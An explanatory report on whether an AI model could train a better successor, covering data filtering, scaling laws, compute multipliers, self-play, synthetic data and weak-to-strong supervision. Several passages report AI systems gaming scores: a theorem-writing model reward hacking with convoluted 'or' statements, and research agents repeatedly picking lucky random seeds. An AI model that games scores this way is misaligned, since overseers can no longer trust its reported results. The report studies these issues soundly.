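# Whether a Current AI Model Could Train a Successor Better Than Itself

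## What training a new model involves

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. A computer gives the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next piece of text with the actual text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct prediction more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the network predicts prose, code and mathematics well enough that a few further stages can turn it into an assistant.

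Teams of researchers and engineers direct the training of new models, with growing help from AI. Language models can now work as agents, which use tools to write code, launch jobs on a cluster of processors and read the results. This made it a practical question whether a model could replace these teams and produce a model better than itself. An agent that designs and runs another model's training is a trainer, and the resulting model is its successor. Much of the trainer's work is choosing the recipe, which is everything that specifies a training run: the data, the network's design, the settings and the order of the stages.

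### From web pages to a finished model

The work starts with text, most of which is not worth using. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the filtering for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The company began with 245 billion web pages, and removing exact copies left 97 billion documents. The English and technical documents among these held 111 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words, the units a model reads). Removing near-copies cut that to 52.7 trillion, simple rules about features such as document length cut it to 19.5 trillion, and small classifiers that score quality cut it to 9.7 trillion. To help choose the rules, software listed candidates and measured how much each one raised the average quality of the remaining text per token removed, using a language model to judge quality. The team then inspected the documents that each leading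 rule would delete, and sometimes adjusted the rule or chose a lower-ranked one.

A trainer doesn't have to repeat all of this work, because others have published their results. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which come from a public collection by the chip company NVIDIA.

The next step is to choose the data mixture, which is the share of training data that comes from each source. Beam's was about 35% English web text, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics and 5% other languages. Teams choose these shares mostly by trial. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) took a model near the end of its training, trained it further on each of four candidate mixtures for 10 billion tokens, and used the only mixture that improved every benchmark score for the next 150 billion. Other teams train proxy models, which are small and take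 little compute, to predict which mixture will work for a large model. The procedure in *Olmix* (2026), which revises a mixture as the available data changes, takes 267 to 832 proxy runs if every revision starts afresh and 77 to 268 if it reuses earlier results.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gets less attention. The Motif team trained its own and compared it with others by how many bytes of text each token covers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that in-house tokenizers gave somewhat better models, but that the team used an existing one from OpenAI because it fitted the company's other tools. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) kept the previous version's tokenizer for their family of models, which has published data, code and training logs.

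The architecture sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how information moves between them. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token, because each of its larger layers contains 256 alternative blocks ("experts") and sends each token through eight of them. Designers judge such choices by speed and by loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. Microsoft AI tried putting experts in every layer instead of every second one. That design was 0.94 times as efficient per unit of computation as the one the team kept, but only 0.73 times as efficient per unit of time on the real machines, which counted against it.

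The optimiser is the rule that converts prediction errors into changes to the parameters. It comes with hyperparameters, settings that the team fixes before training, such as the learning rate (how large each change is) and the batch size (how much text the network processes between changes). Reflection AI tested many settings on small models, fitted a formula that predicts the best learning rate from model size, amount of data and batch size, and used it to set the rate for the large model. Much of any training recipe comes from earlier work. Reflection AI took some of its formula's exponents from earlier papers, and Ettinger and colleagues mostly kept the previous version's hyperparameters.

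Both companies test proposed changes on a "ladder" of models of increasing size. Reflection AI's ladder ran from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. The team accepted a change if it reliably saved compute across the sizes without making training unstable or hurting later test results. The team treated savings below 5% as noise. Microsoft AI builds accepted changes into its next baseline and tests new proposals against it.

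These trials can mislead for several reasons, and even when a result is clear, someone may still have to choose which measure to rely on. In one series of experiments in *ArchSpace* (2026), every run ended within 1% of the lowest loss, but the recipe with the lowest loss did not have the best benchmark score.

Then the team starts pre-training, the long run in which the full-sized model learns to predict text. Beam's took just under four weeks on 6,144 processors. Few recipe decisions remain by this point, and the engineers mostly keep the run stable and restart it when hardware fails. A shorter stage of training on selected material, called midtraining, often follows.

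Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful. In fine-tuning, the team trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Teams choose the settings for post-training by comparing repeated runs. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their larger model with four different learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, and then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming the results. They explain that the theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, is less developed, so they must search for good settings again for each base model. Post-training can also use more processor time than pre-training, as it did for Beam,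 whose reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 processors for four weeks.

Every choice above depends on an evaluation score. Small models often do no better than chance on difficult tests, which makes the scores useless for comparing recipes. Ettinger and colleagues therefore evaluated their small models in bits per byte, which measures how improbable the correct answer is under the model, per byte of text. It is lower for better models, does not depend on the tokenizer, and starts to change before test scores do. They also held out four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until release, so nobody could optimise for them during development.

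The final training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 56 days on up to 1,024 processors, and post-training began after about 47 days. It would have cost about $2.75 million at market prices, excluding the cost of developing the recipe, which the team did on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Across the field, experiments cost more than final runs.

### The scaling law

Small trials are worth running because loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The usual formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind made standard in 2022, is

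L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with infinite data because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the loss added because the model is finite, and B/D^β is the loss added because the data is finite. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models and fitting the equation to the results.

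N and D compete for the same budget. Each token passes through the whole network, so the compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, derive what follows if one spends C as well as possible. At the minimum of L for fixed C, the two penalties satisfy

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

since otherwise a shift of compute from parameters to data, or back, would lower the loss. Combining this condition with C = 6ND makes the best N grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting both back into the formula leaves

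L − E ∝ C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

The difference L − E is the reducible loss, the only part that a better recipe or a bigger budget can remove. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, γ = αβ/(α + β) = 0.0952/0.62, or about 0.154.

That value is too low. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, which gives γ ≈ 0.178. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. The old fit also implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new fit gives about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their own model, Chinchilla. *Universal scaling law* (2026) quotes a much newer law from Microsoft,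 for a model of 2.8 trillion parameters, in which reducible loss falls as C^(−0.177). The architecture and data are different, so the close match may be partly luck, but 0.18 is a better working number than 0.15.

### The compute multiplier

Differences in loss are hard to interpret by themselves, so researchers convert them into compute. A recipe's compute multiplier is the factor m such that the recipe, using compute C, does as well as a reference recipe using mC. The recipe needs less compute than the reference when m is above 1 and more when m is below 1. Reflection AI calls this "compute efficiency", and Microsoft AI calls it "efficiency gain".

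If a trainer spends 3 units of compute to reach a loss that experts would have reached with 1, its multiplier m is 1/3. At equal compute, its reducible loss is higher than the experts' by a factor of (1/m)^γ, which is 3^0.154 ≈ 1.18 with the original exponent and 3^0.178 ≈ 1.22 with the corrected one.

The total loss changes far less. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The corrected formula gives it a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Wasting two thirds of the same compute would raise the total to about 2.01, so a trainer could waste most of its compute and still produce a loss curve that looks respectable. Small gains are also hard to confirm, because a 5% saving in compute changes the reducible loss by less than 1%.

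A multiplier should also be reported with its conditions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines it only at a given level of compute, because the advantage of one method over another can change with scale. Microsoft AI finds that the benefits of new designs and datasets often shrink as compute budgets grow. Both methods must also be evaluated on the same test text. Lourie and colleagues add that equal loss indicates equal ability only when the training data is the same, so a multiplier for a new data mixture needs to be checked against results on actual tasks. The formula covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning.

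### What would count as success

A successor can be better than an earlier model because it was trained with more compute under a known recipe, or because its recipe was better at the same compute. On the corrected exponent, ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by about a third without any new ideas. Chinchilla is the classic example of a better recipe. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that it outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute on a quarter of the data. For these two model sizes, the corrected formula gives Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and data a multiplier of roughly 1.9 over Gopher's.

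An agent with a published recipe and a large enough cluster might therefore beat an older model while showing little skill in research. "Better than itself" is too loose a test, and three standards separate the possibilities:

1. The trainer improves a smaller model.
2. The trainer matches expert humans' recipe at equal compute.
3. The trainer's successor outperforms the trainer itself.

Whether a model can train a better successor depends on its compute budget as well as its research skill. Suppose the model was itself trained with compute C₀ under the experts' recipe, and it now has compute C, which its own recipe uses m times as efficiently as theirs would. As far as pre-training goes, its successor will be better if mC exceeds C₀. A model with a multiplier of 1/3 could therefore train a better successor with a little over three times C₀, despite being a much worse researcher than the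 people it replaced. A model that equals the experts but receives a tenth of C₀ will produce a successor weaker than itself.

Whether an AI system matches human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. It assigns a multiplier of 2 to a system that reaches the human expert's final score with 20 units of compute when the expert needed 40. *TasteVal* cautions that the result depends on the tasks, the budget and the skill of the experts used as the baseline. A published training recipe is probably easier to beat than a leading laboratory's unpublished one.

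Any such claim should also specify how much people did. Under the closest supervision, an agent proposes each change and a person approves it before anything runs. With less supervision, the person approves only the expensive or irreversible steps, such as the final data mixture and the launch of the large run. With less still, people supply a goal, a budget and some starting code, and look only at the finished model. With no human involvement, the AI system chooses what to build as well as how to build it.

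In the 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Clark expects a demonstration with a model short of the frontier sooner, within a year or two. The forecast rests on Clark's judgment that AI can already automate much of the engineering in AI development, perhaps all of it. Clark leaves open how much of the research AI can automate, but argues that most progress comes from scaling a working system, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

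Intermediate degrees of autonomy are easy to overstate. An agent that runs for a week without a message from anyone may still be using a tokenizer, a filtered corpus, a training program and a set of benchmarks that people chose. The result then depends partly on the years of human trial and error behind each of them.

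## Whether a weaker model can produce a stronger one

A trainer seems unable to give its successor an ability it lacks. The training examples it writes will contain its mistakes. If it grades the successor's answers, it will sometimes reject correct ones because it does not understand them. By this argument, the successor would at best be a copy of the trainer, and would realistically be somewhat worse.

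Most of what the successor learns does not come through the trainer, although the argument assumes that all of it does. A language model learns about the world mainly from trillions of tokens that the trainer did not write. It can become good at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. The trainer only has to choose a procedure that turns data, compute and rewards into ability.

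Human researchers have already built systems that outperform them. The team behind AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, supplied the rules and a learning algorithm, and the program became better than any human player. Yang (2026), in the slides for a dissertation defence, gives a similar example from physics. Einstein's field equations implied that a universe containing matter could not be static. Einstein believed that the universe was static, so in 1917 he added a term to make the equations agree. It took Hubble's observations of receding galaxies in 1929 to show that the original equations were right and Einstein was wrong.

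These cases prove that a creator can make something more capable than itself, but not that a particular AI model is a good enough trainer to do so, since human researchers needed decades of trial and error to find procedures that work. A weak trainer will have a low compute multiplier, but that alone does not limit the successor to the trainer's level.

### What information theory rules out

The original argument also has a mathematical form, the data-processing inequality. Let X be some unknown fact about the world, Y some data about it, and Z anything computed from Y alone. Then

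I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of computation on Y adds information about X. A successor that learned only from its trainer's output could therefore hold no more information about the world than the trainer does.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, add a result about imitation. If a successor R learns only to predict text written by a model Q, its expected loss is

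H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's text, which does not depend on R. D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. It reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical, so training R to imitate Q does not in itself push R to become better than Q.

Together these results rule out learning new facts about the world in a closed loop, where the model's own output is the only data and imitation is the only goal. They do not apply to a trainer that gives its successor fresh web text, because that text reaches the successor without passing through the trainer. They also leave room for improvement when success is judged by something independent of the model. Zenil and colleagues give the examples of game rules, proof checkers and measured running time, all of which allow a model to write nearly all its own training data and still improve. According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement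 is not near without "symbolic model synthesis". Zenil and colleagues use this term for building and testing explicit structures such as programs or equations, and they write that frontier systems, including Fable and Astra, already incorporate it. The objection is therefore weak against an agent that writes training code, runs it and measures the result.

Even in a closed loop, the inequality limits information, not usable skill. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) points out that the classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. AlphaZero's rules and learning algorithm fit in a short program, so by those measures the trained network contains almost no new information, yet nobody can play at its level just by reading the rules. The paper instead proposes measuring epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited compute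 can learn from data.

Researchers tested the idea by applying simple rules 48 times to rows of 64 cells and training language models to predict the outcome. The models learned to predict the output of one rule almost at once but could not predict the output of another at all. A third rule produced complex patterns that the models learned slowly and only in part. All three rules took the same compute to run, so computation can create material worth learning, but it can also create trivial patterns or noise.

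A model can also learn skills that were not used to produce its data. The author of a murder mystery may choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to infer the culprit from the clues. Finzi and colleagues reproduced this on a small scale with random sequences whose rules they partly hid. Their models learned to infer the hidden rules, although the program that generated the data did not infer them.

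### Answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with a checker is the most direct way to train a model without relying on imitation. Whoever sets up the training needs problems and a checker, but does not need to be able to solve the problems.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,323 theorem statements. The model already had extensive training in Lean. In each round it wrote eight attempted proofs of every theorem, Lean checked them, and training reinforced the correct proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time.

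This stops working on the hardest theorems because there is nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. The team therefore added a form of self-play in which a second copy of the model, the conjecturer, took each unsolved theorem and wrote an easier, related one for the solver to practise on. The conjecturer received no reward if the solver never proved the new theorem or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise, its reward increased with the theorem's difficulty.

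When the conjecturer was rewarded only for difficulty, it drifted into writing long, convoluted theorems. More than 80% of them ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", and practising on them did not help the solver. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Bailey and colleagues countered it with a third copy of the model, which scored each new theorem for relevance and clarity. From fitted curves, they estimated that the full method would eventually solve about 7% more theorems than reinforcement learning alone.

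After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family could prove in four attempts each. But the small model had by then made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes, so this comparison is little evidence of which model is better on new problems. The method also beat a baseline that sampled many proofs in parallel, so the training added something beyond repeated guessing. Outside help was minor. GPT-5 mini removed faulty theorems, GPT-4.1 mini wrote 2,048 formatting examples, and the researchers revised the scoring instructions by hand.

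### Self-play without a referee, and without data

*SPADE* (2026) traces self-play from TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, to recent methods in which one language model both writes problems and solves them. The rules of backgammon determine who won, but some of the language methods have no comparable way to check an answer. Self-Questioning Language Models starts from only a topic and judges the difficulty of its problems by a majority vote among the model's own answers. The majority can be wrong, and Zenil and colleagues warn that when one model both proposes and judges, a rising score may only mean that the model agrees with itself more.

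The practice material also has to suit the learner. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses the concept of epiplexity to argue that generated data helps only if it contains structure the current model can still learn, which excludes data that is trivial or too hard to learn from.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to pre-training without any human data. Two networks start from random parameters. A generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation, and a learner trains to predict the bytes those programs output. The generator receives a high reward for a program when the parameter changes it would cause in the learner line up with the learner's recent progress. Rewarding unpredictable output would fail, because random bytes are unpredictable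 but teach the learner nothing.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved as a power law in compute. The exponents were comparable to those from training on natural data directly. Programs drawn at random from the same language gave much slower progress, so the generator's search for useful programs mattered. By round 512, the generator had found a program that outputs the Fibonacci sequence, while a random sample of 164 million programs contained none. Human-designed artificial grammars still worked better for text and code.

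To explain the result, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the scaling law in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information about the particular world that produced the data, and D_u is the amount of general structure, such as copying, recursion and nesting. Self-play can increase only D_u. As the data-processing inequality requires, it cannot teach a model facts about the world, such as the capital of France. The experiments used only models below 25 million parameters, and the team chose the hyperparameters using natural text and DNA. Nobody yet knows whether the method helps models large enough to be useful.

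### Training on generated text

A more practical approach is to keep a human corpus and have a model write additional text based on it. The known danger is model collapse, in which successive models lose quality or variety as they train on one another's output.

Zenil and colleagues isolate one cause with a toy model. Each generation is a list of probabilities, and the next generation's probabilities are the outcome frequencies in N samples drawn from it. A rare outcome missing from the samples disappears for good. The model measures diversity as V = 1 − Σq_i², where q_i is the probability of outcome i. Each generation multiplies the expected value of V by 1 − 1/N. With 1,000 samples per generation, expected diversity falls by about 63% over 1,000 generations.

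If a fraction α of each generation's training target comes from the true distribution, then, ignoring sampling noise, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − α each generation. With α at 10%, only about 12% of the original error is left after 20 generations. The error still eventually vanishes if the fraction falls towards zero slowly enough. A fraction of 1/(t+2) in generation t is slow enough, but with 1/(t+2)² half of the original error never goes away. Zenil and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the experimental literature. They conclude that collapse appears when generated text replaces real text, and that keeping the old data or correcting the generated data can prevent it. A proof checker or a software test can provide that correction even if almost all the text is synthetic.

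*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) tested a mixture of real and generated text at a more realistic scale. The procedure starts with a model trained on a fixed set of web documents. Software finds pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write one document in a pair when given the other. The model then writes billions of tokens of new documents, and a new model trains from scratch on both the real and the generated text.

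For comparison, a baseline model trained for the same number of tokens on the real documents, each repeated about 20 times. Another model trained on as many tokens from a much larger pool of real text, to estimate how much the shortage of data lowers accuracy. The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests, with gains in percentage points over the baseline.

| Model size | Training tokens | Distinct real tokens | Synthetic tokens | Baseline accuracy | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from more real text |
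|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 200 billion | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.66% | 2.32 | 5.54 |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.35% | 0.84 | 1.73 |
| 6 billion | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.29% | 1.32 | 2.26 |

Synthetic text delivered between 42% and 58% of the benefit of more real text, even though automated checks found factual errors in 6.5% to 15.1% of the synthetic documents, against 1.8% of the real ones. A model therefore wrote text that helped to produce a better model of the same size, with no stronger model writing any of it. (A small outside model did help to find the related pairs.)

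The effect looks weaker when measured by how well the models predict text. In the two 1-trillion-token runs, perplexity (a measure derived from loss) on held-out web text fell by only 17% and 29% as much as it did with more real text. The test scores are also noisy. On one science test, the 6-billion-parameter model gained 0.77 points from synthetic text and 0.17 from extra real text, a difference that is probably due to chance.

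The budgets match only in the number of tokens used to train the final model. The method also needs an already trained model and compute to generate the text, so it suits a team short of data more than one short of compute. A human researcher designed the procedure, which leaves open whether an AI trainer could have invented it.

### Why a stronger teacher confuses the result

Yang kept stronger models out of the writing to avoid distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation makes improvement easy. In another of the dissertation's experiments, training on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from Google's Gemini raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors. About half of the worked answers were wrong, and Yang concludes that the model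 mainly learned to write out reasoning it was already capable of. An agent with access to Gemini could have used the same method and reported a large improvement while showing little skill as a trainer.

If a successor beats its trainer but not its teacher, its new ability may have come from the teacher. Such a result is weak evidence of what happens when the trainer is the strongest model available, because it then has no better teacher.

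Using a weaker teacher helps to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the teacher. Yang had GPT-4 Turbo write about the people, things and ideas in 265 books and articles, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the result. The model's accuracy on questions about those works, without access to them, rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. When another 8-billion-parameter model did the writing, accuracy rose with the amount of text at the same rate as with GPT-4 Turbo, but was lower throughout. The growth therefore seems to come from the method, and the higher accuracy from the stronger teacher. A simpler control is to forbid teachers, as the Athanor campaign, a post-training effort covered later, did.

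### Tasks without a checker

No program can decide whether advice is wise or a research proposal is worth pursuing. On such tasks the trainer may have to judge the answers itself, which would strengthen the argument that it cannot teach a successor abilities it lacks. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, tests this argument directly.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger pre-trained model on those labels, mistakes included. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

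(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only copies its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches its own ceiling scores 1. On language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 recovered roughly half the gap between the supervisor's performance and its own ceiling. Adding a term to the loss that favoured confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Recovery was poor at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to a judgment that nobody can check.

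Burns and colleagues explain that the student already has the skills from pre-training, so the supervisor's labels only need to indicate which ones to use. This fits the view that ability comes mainly from data and compute, but the experiment begins with a strong model that people had already pre-trained.

Later work found limits. In image classification, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that recovery falls steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widens. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree. According to the paper, too much training also makes the student fit the supervisor's errors.

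In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student on a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor's guesses about which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. But they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some repeatedly picked lucky random seeds, so part of the gain may come from selection.

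The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The agents also had a score to improve, because the researchers knew the correct labels. The agents would have no such score on a task that nobody can grade, and Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck. Zenil and colleagues add that a system that keeps widening its abilities must also improve its evaluator, which makes it harder to keep the evaluator independent. Much of a trainer's work avoids this problem, since the loss on held-out human text will reveal a bad learning rate even if the trainer doesn't understand why it is bad. The danger is greater in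 post-training, where a flawed evaluation can produce a successor that is better only at that evaluation.

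## Choosing the training data

Most of what a successor knows comes from text that its trainer did not write, so the choice of text matters a great deal. A public contest gives some idea of how much. Contributors to nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source program for training small language models, compete to reduce the time it takes, on eight processors, to train a model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) on CORE, an average score over 22 tests. In March 2026, nanochat switched its training data from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, to ClimbMix, a corpus from NVIDIA. On nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or by 27%. The two previous records, which came from a coarser number format and a larger batch size, had each saved about 5%.

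The new record also used a slightly smaller model and more text per parameter, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. CORE scores also vary between identical runs. When Karpathy repeated the ClimbMix training seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Three runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565, and without the best run the average would have been below it too. Karpathy still describes the gain as clear and immediate. Earlier attempts to switch to other well-known corpora had all made the results worse.

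After filtering out poor documents and before setting the mixture, developers often do selection, which means choosing which of the remaining documents to use when there are more than the compute budget allows.

Much of ClimbMix's quality comes from how its data is mixed. The method in *Nemotron-CLIMB* (2025) groups documents into clusters by meaning, then searches over several rounds for the best share of each cluster. It uses a small proxy model to test mixtures and a program to predict how untested ones will perform. According to NVIDIA's *CLIMB* page, the search optimised for only three tests of common sense and school science, but scores on the other tests also rose.

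### Finding a mixture with small models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, searched for a good mixture with very small proxy models. They used 17 sources from the Pile, a public collection that includes web pages, legal opinions, patents and code. Their method has four steps:

1. **Sample mixtures.** A program draws 512 random sets of shares. On average they reflect how much text each source has, but they vary widely, and some consist almost entirely of one source.
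2. **Train proxy models.** The team trains a model of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture and measures its loss on held-out web text.
3. **Fit a regression.** A program learns to predict that loss from the 17 shares. The most accurate one, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees.
4. **Pick the predicted best.** The fitted program predicts the loss of a huge number of new mixtures, which takes under ten seconds per million. The team averages the 100 best and trains the large model on the result.

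A toy example with three sources shows how the regression can find a mixture that nobody has tried. Let w, p and c be the shares of web pages, scientific papers and code, which add up to 1. Suppose six proxy runs give these losses:

| Mixture | Loss |
|---|---|
| Web only | 3.0 |
| Papers only | 3.4 |
| Code only | 3.6 |
| Half web, half papers | 2.7 |
| Half web, half code | 2.8 |
| Half papers, half code | 3.0 |

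If each source simply contributed in proportion to its share, half web and half papers would give 3.2, the average of 3.0 and 3.4. The actual loss is 0.5 lower, so the two sources help each other. The product wp can represent this. It equals 1/4 when both shares are one half, so a coefficient of −2 accounts for the missing 0.5. The other two pairs also come out 0.5 below their averages, which gives

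L = 3.0w + 3.4p + 3.6c − 2wp − 2wc − 2pc

A computer can now predict the loss for all 5,151 mixtures in steps of 1% without training anything. The lowest predicted loss is 2.62, at 50% web, 30% papers and 20% code, which is lower than the loss in any of the six runs. Without the product terms, the formula would be a weighted average of three numbers, and its minimum would always be at 100% of a single source, in this case the web.

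RegMix relies on data mixtures keeping the same ranking as models grow. Liu and colleagues checked this by training 64 models of 1 billion parameters, each on 25 billion tokens from a new mixture. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The models differed only in their data, yet the best averaged 4.2 points more than the worst across the tests, and the gap on one test reached 14.6 points.

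The mixture RegMix chose averaged 47.3 on 14 tests, against 45.1 for the mixture people had chosen for the Pile. But training on web text alone gave 46.8, so a very simple rule would have achieved most of the improvement. An earlier automatic method, DoReMi, also scored 46.8, but its search took about ten times as much compute as RegMix's.

The 512 proxy runs together used only about 2% of the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run. This excludes the compute used to decide what to predict. The team had expected loss on Wikipedia to predict test scores best, but learned from the 64 larger models that loss on web text was better. Training those models took more than 2,000 times as much compute as the proxy runs. A trainer can reuse that finding without repeating the runs, but would need a similar amount of compute to produce a successor with unusual strengths if it was unclear which loss to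 minimise.

### Choosing which mixtures to test

Each of the six runs in the toy example uses either a single source or an even split between two. In *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, Mao and Du (2026) argue that an experimenter learns more from such mixtures than from random ones. Statisticians have long used Scheffé models, which are formulas with product terms, for problems such as finding the best proportions of ingredients in a food. Mao and Du applied one to the published RegMix results.

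With 17 sources the formula has 153 terms, and a penalty on complexity cut these to 80. The four strongest interactions paired web text with scientific preprints, biomedical articles, legal opinions and code. These four sources look unhelpful on their own but lower the loss when mixed with web text, so a trainer that graded each source separately would undervalue them. On the 64 larger models, the formula ranked mixtures about as well as LightGBM (correlations of 0.975 and 0.962, with overlapping error ranges), although LightGBM was better on the small models.

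Mao and Du then simulated a proxy experiment in which nearly every share was 0, one half or 1. It matched the ranking accuracy of the original 512 random mixtures with about 25% fewer runs. They trained no new models for this test and used the formula to generate the losses, so the saving depends on the formula being close to the truth. The design also assumes that any source can fill a whole run, but the Enron emails in the Pile amount to less than 2 gigabytes, too little for a proxy run of 1 billion tokens without repetition. And when all the proxies together use 2% of the compute of one modest run, cutting a quarter of them saves little. The method would save more for a team with larger proxies.

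### An agent that writes selection programs

RegMix can adjust only the shares of sources that people have already defined, whereas an agent can write any selection rule that fits in a program. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents choose 14.4 million (2.6%) of the 553 million documents in ClimbMix, about as much data as nanochat uses. ClimbMix is hard to improve on because people had already filtered and mixed it.

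The agents worked from a table of features instead of reading the documents. The table listed each document's length, variety of wording, topic and format labels, and perplexity under a small language model, which is low for predictable text. At each step, the agent wrote a program that used these features to pick documents. Software trained a 125-million-parameter proxy model on a sample of the chosen documents and returned its score, and the agent used the results so far to write another program. Each proxy run took about ten minutes on one processor. Because single runs were noisy, each program got four runs with different seeds.

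GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each made 200 attempts at lowering bits per byte and 200 at raising CORE, or 1,200 programs in total, so the proxy runs took about 800 processor-hours. Computing the features may have taken more compute than that. If the small language model read every document in full, it used roughly ten times the compute needed to train the largest model in the study. Later searches can reuse the features, but a fair compute multiplier for the first search would have to include the compute used to produce them.

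GPT-5.5 wrote both of the winning programs. The one for bits per byte was its 93rd attempt. It fills a third of the places at random to keep the selection broad. For each remaining place it draws three documents at random and gives each a score

s = d + q(d + 1)/2 + l + r

Here d measures variety of wording and q measures how predictable the text is, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The terms l and r lower the score of documents with an unusual length or an unusual number of characters per token. The factor (d + 1)/2 is close to 0 for very repetitive text, so being predictable adds almost nothing to the score of boilerplate. The program then subtracts part of the average score for the document's topic and format, so that a few categories don't dominate the selection. It adds random noise and keeps the highest-scoring of the three.

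The winning program for CORE picks half its documents at random. It chooses the rest by similar features, with a bonus for documents whose neighbours in the corpus also score well.

Meng and colleagues then used both recipes, unchanged, to train larger models, with three runs per result. Lower bits per byte and higher CORE scores are better.

| Parameters | Bits per byte: random selection | Recipe for bits per byte | Recipe for CORE | CORE: random selection | Recipe for bits per byte | Recipe for CORE |
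|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.9484 | 0.9475 | 0.9529 | 0.1041 | 0.1037 | 0.1142 |
| 286 million | 0.8477 | 0.8473 | 0.8474 | 0.1403 | 0.1568 | 0.1430 |
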